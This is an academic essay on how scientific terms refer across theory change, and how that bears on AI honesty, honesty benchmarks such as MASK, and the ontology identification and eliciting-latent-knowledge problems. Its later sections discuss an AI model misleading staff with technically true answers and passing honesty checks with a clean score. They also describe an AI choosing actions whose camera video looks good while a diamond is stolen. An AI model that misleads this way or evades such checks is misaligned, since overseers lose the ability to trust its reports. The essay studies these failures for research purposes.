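Defenders of the causal theory of reference can repair it by bringing descriptions back in. Someone who names a thing by pointing at it also specifies what kind of thing they mean, and a term for an unobservable thing comes with an account of how that thing produces its effects. "Phlogiston" then refers to nothing, because nothing causes burning by leaving the burning object in the way phlogiston theory described.

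Sankey shows that this repair brings back a mild version of incommensurability. A term translates into another theory only if that theory has an expression whose reference can be fixed in the same ways. Oxygen chemistry rules out the description that fixed the reference of "phlogiston", so the term has no translation there. But a term without a translation can still refer to the same thing as a term in the other theory, so the two theories can agree or disagree about the gas in the jar.

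### Different uses of one word

Kitcher (1978, developed in 1993) drops the assumption that a term must refer to the same thing every time someone uses it. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) restates the proposal. On this view, a particular use of a word refers to whatever figures in the best explanation of why the speaker produced it. Scientists generally want to use words as their colleagues do, to name natural kinds, and to be able to specify what they are talking about. These aims can conflict, and different ones take priority on different occasions. A term's "reference potential" is the set of ways a community can fix what the term refers to.

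The reference potential of "dephlogisticated air" includes both contact with the gas in the jar and the description "air without its phlogiston". When Priestley reported that a candle flared in dephlogisticated air, the gas explains the remark, so he was talking about oxygen and said something true. When he speculated about how air might lose its phlogiston, the description explains the remark, and the phrase named nothing. Whether the phrase refers to anything, and so whether a statement using it can be true, depends on the occasion.

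This fits the intuition that Priestley discovered something and was also badly wrong. Kitcher can also concede that Kuhn and Feyerabend were partly right, because old and new terms often have different reference potentials. If incommensurability means only that, it is common, but it doesn't prevent later scientists from specifying, in their own language, what each earlier use referred to.

It is hard to tell which uses of the phrase referred to oxygen. Most of Priestley's remarks were probably prompted by both the gas and the theory, and a sentence like "Dephlogisticated air supports combustion because it can absorb more phlogiston" relies on both. An interpreter risks deciding that a use referred to oxygen just when that makes the remark true. Sankey adds that translating one use at a time removes a belief that Priestley conveyed. Priestley used a single phrase because he thought the gas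 in the jar and the air without phlogiston were the same thing, and this is lost when the phrase becomes "oxygen" in some places and a failed description in others.

### Two masses

With phlogiston, the question was whether a word named anything. Newton's "mass" raises the problem of too many candidates. Special relativity contains two quantities that behave like Newton's mass at low speeds. A body's rest mass, which physicists also call proper mass, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass grows with its speed v relative to the observer:

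relativistic mass = γ × rest mass, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. For a one-tonne car at 30 metres per second, the two differ by about five billionths of a gram. No Newtonian had any reason to distinguish them.

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that nothing in Newtonian usage settles whether "mass" named rest mass or relativistic mass. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the proposal, "mass" did not determinately refer to either one but partially referred to both, a relation called partial denotation. Field's claim is limited to particular words, whereas Putnam later argued that every theory has unintended interpretations and that reference is therefore indeterminate in general.

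Consider a body with a rest mass of 1 kg travelling at 0.6c. Here v²/c² is 0.36, the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, and γ is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The relativistic mass is therefore 1.25 kg. The momentum, according to relativity, is 1.25 × 1 × 0.6c = 0.75c (in kg). A Newtonian would have accepted both of these sentences:

- Momentum is mass times velocity.
- Mass is the same for all observers.

The momentum sentence is true if "mass" means relativistic mass, because 1.25 × 0.6c = 0.75c, and false if it means rest mass, because 1 × 0.6c is only 0.6c. The sentence about observers is true of rest mass, which is 1 kg for everyone. It is false of relativistic mass, which is 1.25 kg for someone watching the body pass and 1 kg for someone travelling with it.

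Field's approach leads to a rule for sentences with indeterminate terms. An admissible reading assigns each such term one of the things it partially denotes and keeps that assignment throughout the sentence. The sentence is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

| Sentence | "Mass" = rest mass | "Mass" = relativistic mass | Verdict |
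|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | neither |
| Mass is the same for all observers | true | false | neither |
| Both of those sentences hold | false | false | false |
| At least one of them holds | true | true | true |

The conjunction is false even though neither of its parts is false, which normally can't happen. This looks odd as logic, but it is a reasonable description of the Newtonian's position. The two claims were wrong together, and nothing about the word "mass" determines which one was at fault.

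The result depends on keeping the reading fixed within the sentence. If "mass" could mean relativistic mass in the first half and rest mass in the second, the conjunction would be true on that mixed reading, and Field's rule would count it as neither true nor false. Field's rule and Kitcher's proposal can therefore disagree. If a Newtonian's remarks about momentum and about observers referred to different quantities, both remarks could have been true when made.

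The choice of reading doesn't matter for most of what Newtonians said about everyday objects. "This car has a mass of about a tonne" is true on both. Some Newtonian statements are false on both. The physicist Matt Strassler points out that "force is mass times acceleration" is not true in general, even if one uses relativistic mass. If someone pushes the body moving at 0.6c in its direction of motion, the force is γ³ ≈ 1.95 times the rest mass times the acceleration, so neither 1 kg nor 1.25 kg gives the right answer.

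John Earman and Arthur Fine objected in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977) that the term "mass" was never indeterminate. The obvious candidate for its single meaning is rest mass. Newtonians thought of mass as the amount of matter in a body, which shouldn't depend on the observer. Einstein also came to avoid relativistic mass, and Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* discusses a letter in which Einstein called it improper to speak of the relativistic mass of a moving body. If relativistic mass is just a misleading name for a body's energy divided by c², rest mass may be the only serious candidate.

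The momentum sentence need not count against this reading, because relativity has another measure of velocity, the distance a body covers per second on its own clock. At 0.6c that clock runs slow by a factor of 1.25, so the body's velocity by its own time is 0.75c. Multiplying this velocity by the rest mass gives the correct momentum. If "velocity" refers to this measure, both Newtonian sentences are true.

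But Newtonians had no reason to distinguish the two clocks either, so this may only move the indeterminacy from "mass" to "velocity". If both words can vary, there are four readings instead of two. The momentum sentence is true on two of them, and on one of those (rest mass with the body's own clock) both sentences are true together. The conjunction then changes from false to neither true nor false. So the verdicts from Field's rule depend on which readings are admissible.

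It isn't obvious whether Field or his opponents are right. Present-day physicists' preference for rest mass doesn't establish what people meant by "mass" in 1750. Field needs the different strands of Newtonian usage, taken together, to fit the two quantities about equally well, whereas an opponent needs the idea of an amount of matter to count for more than the momentum law. Papineau agrees with Field that both quantities fit the original definition and that physicists needed a further criterion to choose between them. He gives "gene" as another example, because several kinds of DNA segment meet the undisputed criteria for being a gene. Even if Field were wrong about mass, it would be surprising if no scientific term had ever been indeterminate in this way.

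### When a successful term must have a counterpart

So far the verdicts have depended on judgements about what a speaker meant. Gerhard Schurz starts instead from what the old theory could predict. Phlogiston chemists could predict what a metal would do in acid from how it behaved when roasted. Roasting results alone don't justify that prediction, so the theory had to connect the two through a property of the metal, its richness in phlogiston.

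Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, writes such a property as φ and requires the old theory to link it to at least two kinds of test:

- in test A₁, x has φ if and only if result R₁ occurs
- in test A₂, x has φ if and only if result R₂ occurs

These links imply that anything showing R₁ in the first test will show R₂ in the second. Now suppose that a new theory makes the same predictions, and derives them through its own description of x. Both theories have to describe the tests and results in shared terms, and neither may imply, from the nature of a substance alone, which tests people will perform on it. Schurz's correspondence theorem states that the new theory must then contain some expression φ\* such that, in these tests,

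x has φ if and only if x has φ\*

In the proof, φ and φ\* both go with R₁ in the first test and with R₂ in the second, so they go with each other. Showing that the new theory has a suitable φ\* is harder. The assumptions initially guarantee only a description that goes with R₁ and another that goes with its absence. Schurz uses the condition about which tests people perform to show that each description is the negation of the other.

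"Rich in phlogiston" corresponds to "electropositive", which roughly means ready to give up electrons. "Dephlogistication", the release of phlogiston, corresponds to giving electrons to a bonding partner. "Phlogiston" on its own has no counterpart, because the chemists' tests never identified it separately. "Zinc loses phlogiston in acid" is therefore partly true. It is right about how zinc relates to the test results but wrong about what happens inside the zinc, since no special substance leaves it. One could probably treat Priestley's sentence the same way, by matching air that readily takes up phlogiston with a gas that readily takes up electrons, as oxygen does.

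Schurz also matches the amount of caloric in a body to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and the speed at which the ether oscillates in Augustin Fresnel's theory of light to the strength of the electromagnetic field. So caloric has as good a counterpart as many terms that scientists kept. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, also holds that some central terms of phlogiston theory can count as referring, but thinks the key issue is that the theory correctly described part of the causal structure of the world, not whether its terms refer.

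The theorem has fairly demanding conditions. It doesn't help with theories that posit a separate cause for each effect, as Aristotle's physics did for different kinds of motion. Feyerabend would also have denied that the two theories share terms for results, since he held that even observation statements get their meaning from theories. Sharing those terms looks like a mild requirement in this case, because Priestley and Lavoisier could surely agree that a mouse had revived. A more serious limit is that "φ\* is what the old term referred to" follows only if the new theory is at least partly true.

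The guarantee also covers only the tests in which the old theory succeeded. Several expressions in the new theory may match φ in those tests but differ from one another elsewhere. In Schurz's example, rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal wherever Newtonian physics worked but diverge at high speeds. Taking "either one or the other" as the counterpart formally restores uniqueness, but Schurz concedes that this doesn't remove the ambiguity. For the same reason, in the case of the laboratory's sample of dead bacteria, the theorem doesn't determine whether the counterpart of "contaminated" is foreign DNA or live cells.

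All these verdicts rely on hindsight, and some terms in current theories are probably in the same position as the abandoned ones. In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field gives the example of the Ricci tensor, a quantity in Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists generally expect a quantum theory of gravity to replace such quantities at very small scales, but don't yet know what the replacements will be. Field thinks the term is unlikely to refer straightforwardly and also unlikely to refer straightforwardly to nothing.

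Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a test that scientists could apply before their theory is replaced, which is to ask whether they can specify what a term is supposed to name using only the range of conditions in which the theory is accurate. Rivat argues that this works well for effective theories, which physicists build to apply only within a limited range. The test should be harder to apply when nobody knows in advance the range in which a theory is accurate, as was the case for Newtonians and mass before 1905.

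## What an honest answer is when the question's concepts no longer fit

Historians can take their time over what Priestley's words referred to. A technician who asks the laboratory's new model "Is this sample contaminated?" needs an answer before the next procedure starts, and the obvious advice to the model is to say what it believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write that advice as a condition on every statement S:

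states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

In words, an honest AI system asserts only what it believes. The condition assumes that S expresses something the system could believe. S does so for the predecessor, because a high c amounts to a belief that the sample is contaminated. The successor's beliefs about the tube of dead bacteria concern DNA, live cells and test results, and it is hard to identify any of them as the belief that the sample is contaminated or the belief that it isn't.

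The successor's behaviour doesn't settle what it believes either. Evans and colleagues leave open how to ascribe beliefs to AI systems, but they expect a good method to pick beliefs that predict what a system does where it is competent and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. If the successor believed the sample was contaminated, we would expect it to warn against both the culture plate and the genetic test, but it warns only against the genetic test. If it believed the sample was not contaminated, we would expect no warning at all. Neither belief corresponds to any one variable inside the model.

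Under a strict reading, honesty therefore forbids both "yes" and "no" but allows silence. Evans and colleagues point out that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements is trivially honest. But a screening model that gives no answer on the difficult samples is not much use.

### Four rules for answering

There are at least four things the model could do instead:

- **Nearest reading.** The model picks whichever of its own concepts comes closest to the old one and answers yes or no on that basis.
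- **Informed asker.** The model gives the answer the asker would give if they knew what the model knows.
- **Failed concept.** The model tells the asker that the question rests on a concept that fails, and gives no yes or no.
- **Every reading.** The model tells the asker that the answer depends on what the question means, and answers it on each reading.

The tube of dead bacteria tests these rules on a concept that has split, while the successor that predicts the laboratory's measurements from handling records alone tests them on one that has disappeared. In this second case, the tube spent six hours out of the refrigerator during a night shift, and the model assigns an 80% probability to growth on a culture plate.

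The remaining case involves a hazard that the old concept never covered. The successor has an exact counterpart of c whose value is low, so the sample is not contaminated. But the successor also predicts that the batch will make patients ill through an unnamed combination of protein structure and storage temperature.

| Rule | Split concept (dead bacteria) | Dropped concept (handling records) | Hazard outside the concept |
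|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest reading | "Contaminated" | "Contaminated", from a correlation with old labels | "No" |
| Informed asker | Depends on the next procedure | "Probably contaminated" | "No", unless the rule covers the purpose of the question |
| Failed concept | Overstated | True only of the model | False |
| Every reading | "Foreign DNA, no live cells" | No readings to give | "No" on all of them |

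The nearest-reading rule requires a measure of closeness, and the natural one is agreement with the laboratory's 200 archived labels. Reading "contaminated" as "contains foreign DNA" matches those labels slightly better than reading it as "contains live cells", so the model answers "contaminated". A technician who only wants to culture the sample will then throw away something usable. The answer depends entirely on the four archived samples of dead bacteria, without which the two readings would tie.

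An informed asker would call the sample contaminated before a genetic test and probably clean before a culture, so the answer under this rule depends on the question's purpose. But the model has to guess that purpose, and "what the asker would say if they knew" may have no single answer. Someone who first learned about the DNA might settle on a different use of "contaminated" from someone who first learned that nothing grew on the plate. The answer is also a prediction about the technician, not a belief about the tube, and it is honest if everyone understands it as a prediction.

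It could also be easier for a model to learn to predict what a technician would conclude from the available evidence than to report what it knows. The two answers match unless the evidence is misleading, and a theorem on eliciting latent knowledge gives some reason to doubt that training on correct answers can teach a model to give the honest one.

The failed-concept rule doesn't distinguish between two claims: that a word refers to nothing in the world, as with "phlogiston", and that the model has no belief on the subject. The successor that works from handling records can truthfully tell the technician that it doesn't represent what is in the tube but expects the plate to show growth. It would be false to add that contamination is a confused idea, since some tubes still contain mould. The rule is also too strong for the dead bacteria, because the concept applies clearly to nearly all the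 archive.

Giving every reading looks best for the split concept. The successor believes both parts of "foreign DNA, no live cells," and the technician can work out the rest. This only works if the readings have names, which they may not if the mismatch is messy. It also takes the reader more time. Evans and colleagues discuss a similar problem with letting AI systems make any claim that has enough caveats, since the systems could end up adding caveats to every statement. They expect users to prefer systems that use caveats sparingly.

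None of the rules handles the unnamed hazard. The model's "no" is true on every reading of the question and matches what the model believes. An informed technician would agree that the sample isn't contaminated, but would still stop the shipment. To get the warning, we have to require more of the model than a faithful answer to the question.

### True answers that mislead

Philosophers of language have long distinguished lying from misleading. Stokke's *Lying and Misleading in Discourse* retells a standard legal case. At his company's bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever held Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston replied that the company had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but Bronston had also held a large personal account. The US Supreme Court ruled that a merely misleading statement is not perjury.

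Saul (2012), in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*, defines a lie as saying something one believes to be false in a context where one vouches for its truth, leaving aside slips of the tongue and figures of speech. On this definition the successor's "no" isn't a lie, but the successor is misleading the staff if it knows they will take "no" as permission to ship the batch.

Saul argues that misleading someone is not, in general, morally better than lying to them. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (Barber 2019) reconstructs the argument as saying that the difference could matter only through the outcome, the motive or the method, but that outcome and motive can be the same in both cases and the difference in method is trivial. Barber agrees that lying isn't a special moral category but thinks method can matter in other ways. For example, it matters whether you ask for someone's rarely used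 bicycle or take it at night, even if the result is the same. Barber proposes a category of "communicative dishonesty", which depends on what a speaker expresses, whether outright or by insinuation. It is wider than lying but leaves out some attempts to deceive, such as Kant's example of putting luggage outside your door so that the neighbours think you are leaving on a journey.

Whoever is right about people, the argument from outcomes seems to be the one that matters for a laboratory, because the patients fall ill whether the model answered "the batch is safe" or "the sample isn't contaminated".

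Evans and colleagues draw a similar line for AI. A narrowly truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while a broadly truthful one also avoids using true statements to mislead. They recommend the narrow standard as a first target because the broad one is too vague to enforce. The narrow standard almost never requires a system to volunteer anything, so the bare "no" meets it.

Evans and colleagues propose letting users ask follow-up questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. A user might ask whether they would change their mind after a day of independent research. That works well against cherry-picked evidence. It could fail with the unnamed hazard, because a technician would probably not discover it in a day, and the model could truthfully answer no. Asking "Is that everything you know about the topic?" is better, if the model counts the hazard as part of the topic. Evans and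 colleagues also propose independent auditors whose likely verdict a user could ask about, but they want evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the systems they judge, and in an ontology shift the evaluators don't.

Split concepts create a different loophole. Saul discusses a nurse who holds up a bottle of heart medicine and asks whether Dave, a patient, has had enough. Another nurse, who wants Dave to die, answers "Dave's had enough." This answer can reasonably be completed in several ways (enough heart medicine, enough of what's in that bottle). Saul's definition counts such a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes every acceptable completion is false.

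Saul wrote this about incomplete sentences, so applying it to a word like "contaminated" is a stretch, but the situations are similar. The successor believes that the dead-bacteria sample is clean in one sense and contaminated in another. It could tell the manager "clean" and an auditor "contaminated" without lying to either. This resembles the partial denotation of Newton's "mass", except that here the speaker can choose what to say. A review of *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises the question of what makes a completion acceptable. The answer is as unclear for contamination as it is for Dave's medicine.

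The same words can also be a lie in one conversation and only misleading in another. In Stokke's example, Doris once insulted her boss Sean at a party. They stayed friends, and she later lost her job in a round of cuts. "She insulted Sean at a party" is a lie as an answer to "Why did Doris lose her job?" but only misleading as an answer to "How is Doris's relationship with Sean?" In the second conversation, the speaker can still admit that the two are friends without contradicting the answer.

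Suppose a batch sat out overnight and then failed, and the successor model attributes the failure to the unnamed hazard. The answer "It sat out overnight" is a lie if someone asks why the batch failed, but misleading at worst if they ask how the staff handled it. A tester who checks only whether the model believes the batch sat out overnight will judge both answers honest.

### Meaning from outside the model

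The discussion so far has assumed that the successor's own variables determine what it can honestly assert. Many philosophers would object that these variables don't determine what its words mean. Putnam used the example of water to argue that what a word refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) applies this view, called externalism, to AI. When a system labels a person "high risk", Cappelen and Dever argue, the environment and society around the system help determine what the label means, so the computation alone doesn't settle it. They also suggest that the right interpretation of an output may be the one that gives its human interpreters the most knowledge.

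If so, the successor's "contaminated" may mean the same as it does on the laboratory's labels, whatever variables produced the word. Its answers would then be true or false in the ordinary way wherever the staff's usage is settled, and a tester could grade them. This is the best argument I know of that tests of truthfulness can still work after an ontology shift.

Cappelen and Dever explain the content of AI outputs but set aside the content of internal states. Their account therefore helps much less with honesty than with meaning, because honesty depends on whether a statement matches the speaker's belief. Even if "the sample is contaminated" means the same thing in a successor model's report as it does to the staff, the report is honest only if the model also believes that the sample is contaminated. A theory of what the model's outputs mean doesn't settle whether it has that belief.

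An externalist can reply that surroundings fix the content of beliefs too. People who can't tell elms from beeches can still believe there is an elm in the garden, because they defer to others about what "elm" means. This reply might work for a successor that has lost the concept of contamination and picked up the word from human text. It fits the case of the dead bacteria badly, because there the successor isn't missing any facts and the people it would defer to haven't decided what to call the sample.

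Externalism may not hold for every AI system, either. Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that it holds for human languages because of how people happen to behave, for instance by deferring to experts. A system that behaved differently could use English sentences to express contents of its own. They imagine a system that sifts medical, weather and traffic records to explain falling lifespans, and finds a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. If no human category matches that factor, nobody can translate the system's term for it.

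People might still partially understand such a system by finding a human concept that is similar to the system's or overlaps with it. Using a similar concept is much like the nearest-reading rule and carries the same risk. People could also learn the new concept, though this is a remedy for the successor's audience rather than a rule for how the successor should answer.

A *Philosophical Quarterly* review of *Making AI Intelligible* says the book's essential premise is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the matching human sentences. The outputs would still seem to have the same contents after an ontology shift.

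### How old checks fail

An honesty check is informative if the model has a belief about some proposition p, its statement is about p, and p covers what the asker is relying on. An ontology shift can make any of these conditions fail.

The check can flag an honest report when the statement and the belief concern different propositions. This happens when a successor follows the informed-asker rule and changes its answer on learning that the customer only wants to culture the sample. It also happens under the every-reading rule if the answer key allows only yes or no.

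When p leaves out something the asker relies on, the check passes a misleading report. The successor that foresees the hazard that p omits has a low c and answers "no", so the check correctly finds a match. Running the check on a thousand more samples would produce more matches but would not reveal the problem.

When the model has no belief about p, neither a pass nor a fail is evidence of whether it is being honest. For example, the successor that works from handling records imitates a technician both in its neutral answer and in its answer under pressure, so a tester who compares the two is comparing two imitations.

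Flagging an honest report is probably the least harmful of these failures, because somebody is likely to investigate the flag. With either of the other two, a model can be released with a clean score.

### What MASK takes for granted

*The MASK Benchmark* makes the assumption of fixed content unusually easy to see because its method relies on written propositions. One concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A language model judge reads the tested model's answers and assigns each one a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. The judge agreed with human labellers on the final verdict in 86.4% of 150 cases. This agreement supports the judge's reading of the sentences but doesn't test whether a sentence and the model's belief have the same content, though there is little reason to doubt that they do for the poverty rate.

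MASK also excludes subjective and ambiguous items and newly discovered facts. This is sensible for catching lies, but it removes most of the questions that would reveal an ontology shift. MASK is therefore likely to keep working for successor models much longer than a laboratory's contamination test. A developer can infer little from its reliability on settled facts about questions whose concepts have changed.

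MASK has a partial safeguard. The model answers each neutral question three times and, for yes/no propositions, also answers two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, MASK records that the model has "no belief". An indirect question about whether bacteria will grow on a plate might well expose the split concept this way, but it wouldn't expose the successor that imitates technicians, because that model's answers would be consistent.

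A successor could score higher on a MASK-style honesty test simply because fewer of its answers are comparable. Suppose it truthfully says that it has no belief about contamination, or gives every reading of the term. The judge has strict instructions to treat non-committal answers as unresolved, so it would probably label these "no belief", or "evasive" if the model gave them under pressure. MASK counts neither as a lie, and its honesty score is one minus the share of lies.

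Something similar already happens with small models, though the reason is that they know less. A Llama model with one billion weights lied on 13.1% of items, the lowest rate in the paper's full results, but was explicitly honest on only 13.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% and was honest on 47.6%. The official score is the share of items without a lie, so it rates the small model as more honest, at 87% against 73%. The designers saw the problem and repeated their analysis without the "no belief" items. Larger models still tended to score lower, though the correlation was weaker.

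Xiao and colleagues would handle the unresolved cases better. They record a verdict as inconclusive when testers lack enough evidence of a model's judgment, and they want evaluations to report those cases separately, with the denominators stated. They also want developers to keep old failures as regression tests and to retest after each model update. These tests keep the old questions and their old meanings, so a jump in the share of inconclusive verdicts from one model to the next would be a simple warning that a concept had shifted. The laboratory would get this warning only if the new model answers under every reading of a question, rather than having learned to pick one.

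## The ontology identification problem

To get useful answers from a model whose concepts have shifted, people need a translation from its concepts into their own. Researchers first studied this translation as the problem of keeping an artificial agent's goal the same while its model of the world improved.

### Goals written for an old model

Suppose programmers give an agent a goal by assigning a value to every state of the world that its model allows. They have to understand the model to do this, so they will probably start with a simple one of their own design. If the agent later switches to a better model, the values still belong to states that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that should keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The programmers define temperature by the movement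 of atoms, and the agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic objects and may not appear at all.

The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and a reading is only a stand-in for them. For example, an agent whose goal was a high thermometer reading could succeed by heating only the thermometer.

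The alternative is to translate the new model's states into old ones. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent receives a reading that depends on that next state. A map φ takes each state s of the new model to a probability distribution over the old model's states. If U gives the value of each old state, the value of s is the average of U over that distribution, written U(φ(s)).

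There are many possible maps, and de Blanc looks for the one that makes the two models behave most alike. This also requires a return map ψ, from old states to distributions over new ones. Take a state of the new model, translate it with φ, work out the effect of an action in the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. If T₀ and T₁ stand for the effect of an action in the old and new models, then

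T₁ ≈ ψ T₀ φ  and  T₀ ≈ φ T₁ ψ

where each product applies its right-hand factor first. Matching states should also lead to the same sensor readings. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one of them gives low probability to outcomes that the other expects. A computer then searches for the φ and ψ with the smallest total mismatch.

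In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

| New location | Old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
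| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the longer corridor gets a value of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, which is what most people would want.

The map does worse in the middle. An agent at location 3 that steps right always arrives at location 4. If we predict the same step with the old model, the agent starts at old location 2 or 3 with about equal probability and moves to old location 3 or 4. Translating back puts it at location 4 with a probability of only 0.36 and at the right end with a probability of about 0.5. No map could get every step right, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four.

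Whether this matters depends on the goal. If the programmers had wanted the agent to stand at the old second location, the same map would give the new location 2 a value of 1 and the new middle location a value of 0.503. The middle location gets 0.503 because it matches two old locations about equally well, not because there is any doubt about where the agent is. The sample of dead bacteria similarly fits two readings of "contaminated".

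De Blanc describes the procedure as ad hoc. It applies only to models of this kind and would take too much computation for large ones.

### Diamonds and carbon-14

The corridor still has its right end after the model changes, but in *Diamond maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) gives an example in which the new model contains nothing that fits the old definition. He asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond, unlike human welfare, seems to have an exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

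*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the now-defunct explanation site Arbital, describes a case in which programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an AI that models the world as a collection of atoms. The model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The AI's goal can then be written as a short program that counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

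The AI later studies nuclear physics and adopts a model built from protons, neutrons and electrons. In this model, a carbon atom is a pattern of these particles with six protons in the nucleus. The counting program looks for objects of type 6 and finds none, so it returns zero for every possible future, including one full of diamonds. The AI has learned more about diamonds than its programmers knew, but its goal no longer gives it a reason to make any.

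Forcing the AI to keep its atomic model doesn't help. The simplest explanation of the nuclear experiments would then be that an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the AI's camera. The AI would try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and it is hard to guess how it would do so.

The obvious repair is to redefine "carbon atom" as a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and treats finding a general formula for it as an open problem. In practice, the problem is more likely to arise without new physics. An AI would probably discover a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks, and that change could break the counting program just as thoroughly.

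Carbon-14 shows why even complete knowledge of physics might not be enough. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight, which makes it heavier without changing the chemical bonds it forms. The old model used type 6 for every carbon atom, and its programmers had never heard of neutrons, so their definition could naturally become either "six protons" or "six protons and six neutrons".

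The choice of definition affects how many atoms count as diamond. Suppose one atom deep inside a diamond is carbon-14. If any nucleus with six protons is carbon, the atom counts as usual. On the narrower definition, the count falls by five, because the atom drops out and each of its four neighbours now bonds to only three carbon atoms. Yudkowsky's definition stipulates that carbon can have any number of neutrons, so all five atoms count. Most chemists and jewellers would be happy with that, but carbon-14 is radioactive, so a customer who needed a diamond for a sensitive radiation detector might not be.

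Arbital compares the question with whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds, but then learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them, such as empathy and a smaller frontal cortex, but not recursive language. Any definition of "person" in terms of these parts implies an answer about chimpanzees, but the facts about chimpanzee brains don't determine what that answer should be. So translating a goal can involve both finding the right pattern in the new model and finding out what people want, or helping them decide. The article suggests treating these as separate problems, with one method for carrying "carbon" over as if it had a single isotope and another for spotting edge cases and asking people about them.

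*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for many problems, which differ in difficulty and need different methods.

### From goals to reports

The same problem arises for an AI that doesn't want diamonds. Suppose a museum has an AI that only predicts sensor readings, and a curator asks it, "How much diamond is there in the storeroom?" The program that counted type-6 objects now defines what the question means, and it fails on the nuclear model in the same way. The answer to any question in the old vocabulary is a function of the old model's states, like the value U in the corridor example. If U is the amount of diamond, U(φ(s)) is a translated report.

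Questions about the readings are easier. If a program predicts a webcam's output, we know what the prediction means because we can compare it with the actual output. The rest of the program could represent the world in any format. Even if it contained a model of every atom in the storeroom, Arbital's article points out that we have no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model.

Christiano's post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, which preceded the report on eliciting latent knowledge, set out this version of the problem. A person and an AI each have a model in which states of the world produce observations, such as video. The states differ between the two models, but the observations are the same. To answer a question as intended, the AI should work out what is happening in its own model, map the result into the person's model, and answer from there.

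Such a map usually loses information. If the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's doesn't, the map preserves the fact that Alice is sick but drops all information about where the bacteria live, and the course of her illness looks random. Christiano at first expected this loss to be a severe problem, because it could hide something like tiny machines able to overpower people. In the post, he tentatively concludes that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. That is somewhat reassuring about the laboratory's unnamed hazard, provided somebody asks whether patients will fall ill and not just whether the batch is contaminated.

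### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

The later report by Christiano and colleagues turns the idea into a story about a single diamond. A building called the SmartVault protects the diamond with a camera and machinery that is too complicated for people to operate well. The main component of the AI in charge is a predictor, a neural network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

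Some sequences look good because they keep the diamond safe, and others because a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. Nobody can tell the two apart by watching the videos. But the predictor must represent the picture in some form, or it could not have predicted that the camera would go on showing a diamond after the theft. The owner would like to use this information by asking, "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

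The predictor outputs only video, so its developers train another component, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the predictor's internal state. The reporter's intended behavior is easiest to describe if both the predictor and the owner reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with rules that give the probabilities of each variable's values from the values of the variables that point to it. In a small net for the vault, arrows would run from "where the diamond is" and "whether something blocks the camera" to "what the camera shows". Given the values of the observed variables, the net determines probabilities for the rest.

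Suppose the owner believes there is a 1% chance that a thief has taken the diamond, and that a thief would manage to fake the video 1% of the time. The video shows the diamond. The probability that it is gone is then

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand. The predictor uses a different net with different variables, and it may infer from the action sequence that the diamond is almost certainly gone.

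Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets because a real system might reason this way some of the time, and they want a training method that works even then. They don't believe that people or neural networks actually reason with Bayes nets.

The desired reporter is the direct translator, which computes each variable in the human's net from the variables in the predictor's net and answers the question using the human variables. In the SmartVault example, the human's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position. The direct translator goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then sets the human variable to the value that covers those coordinates.

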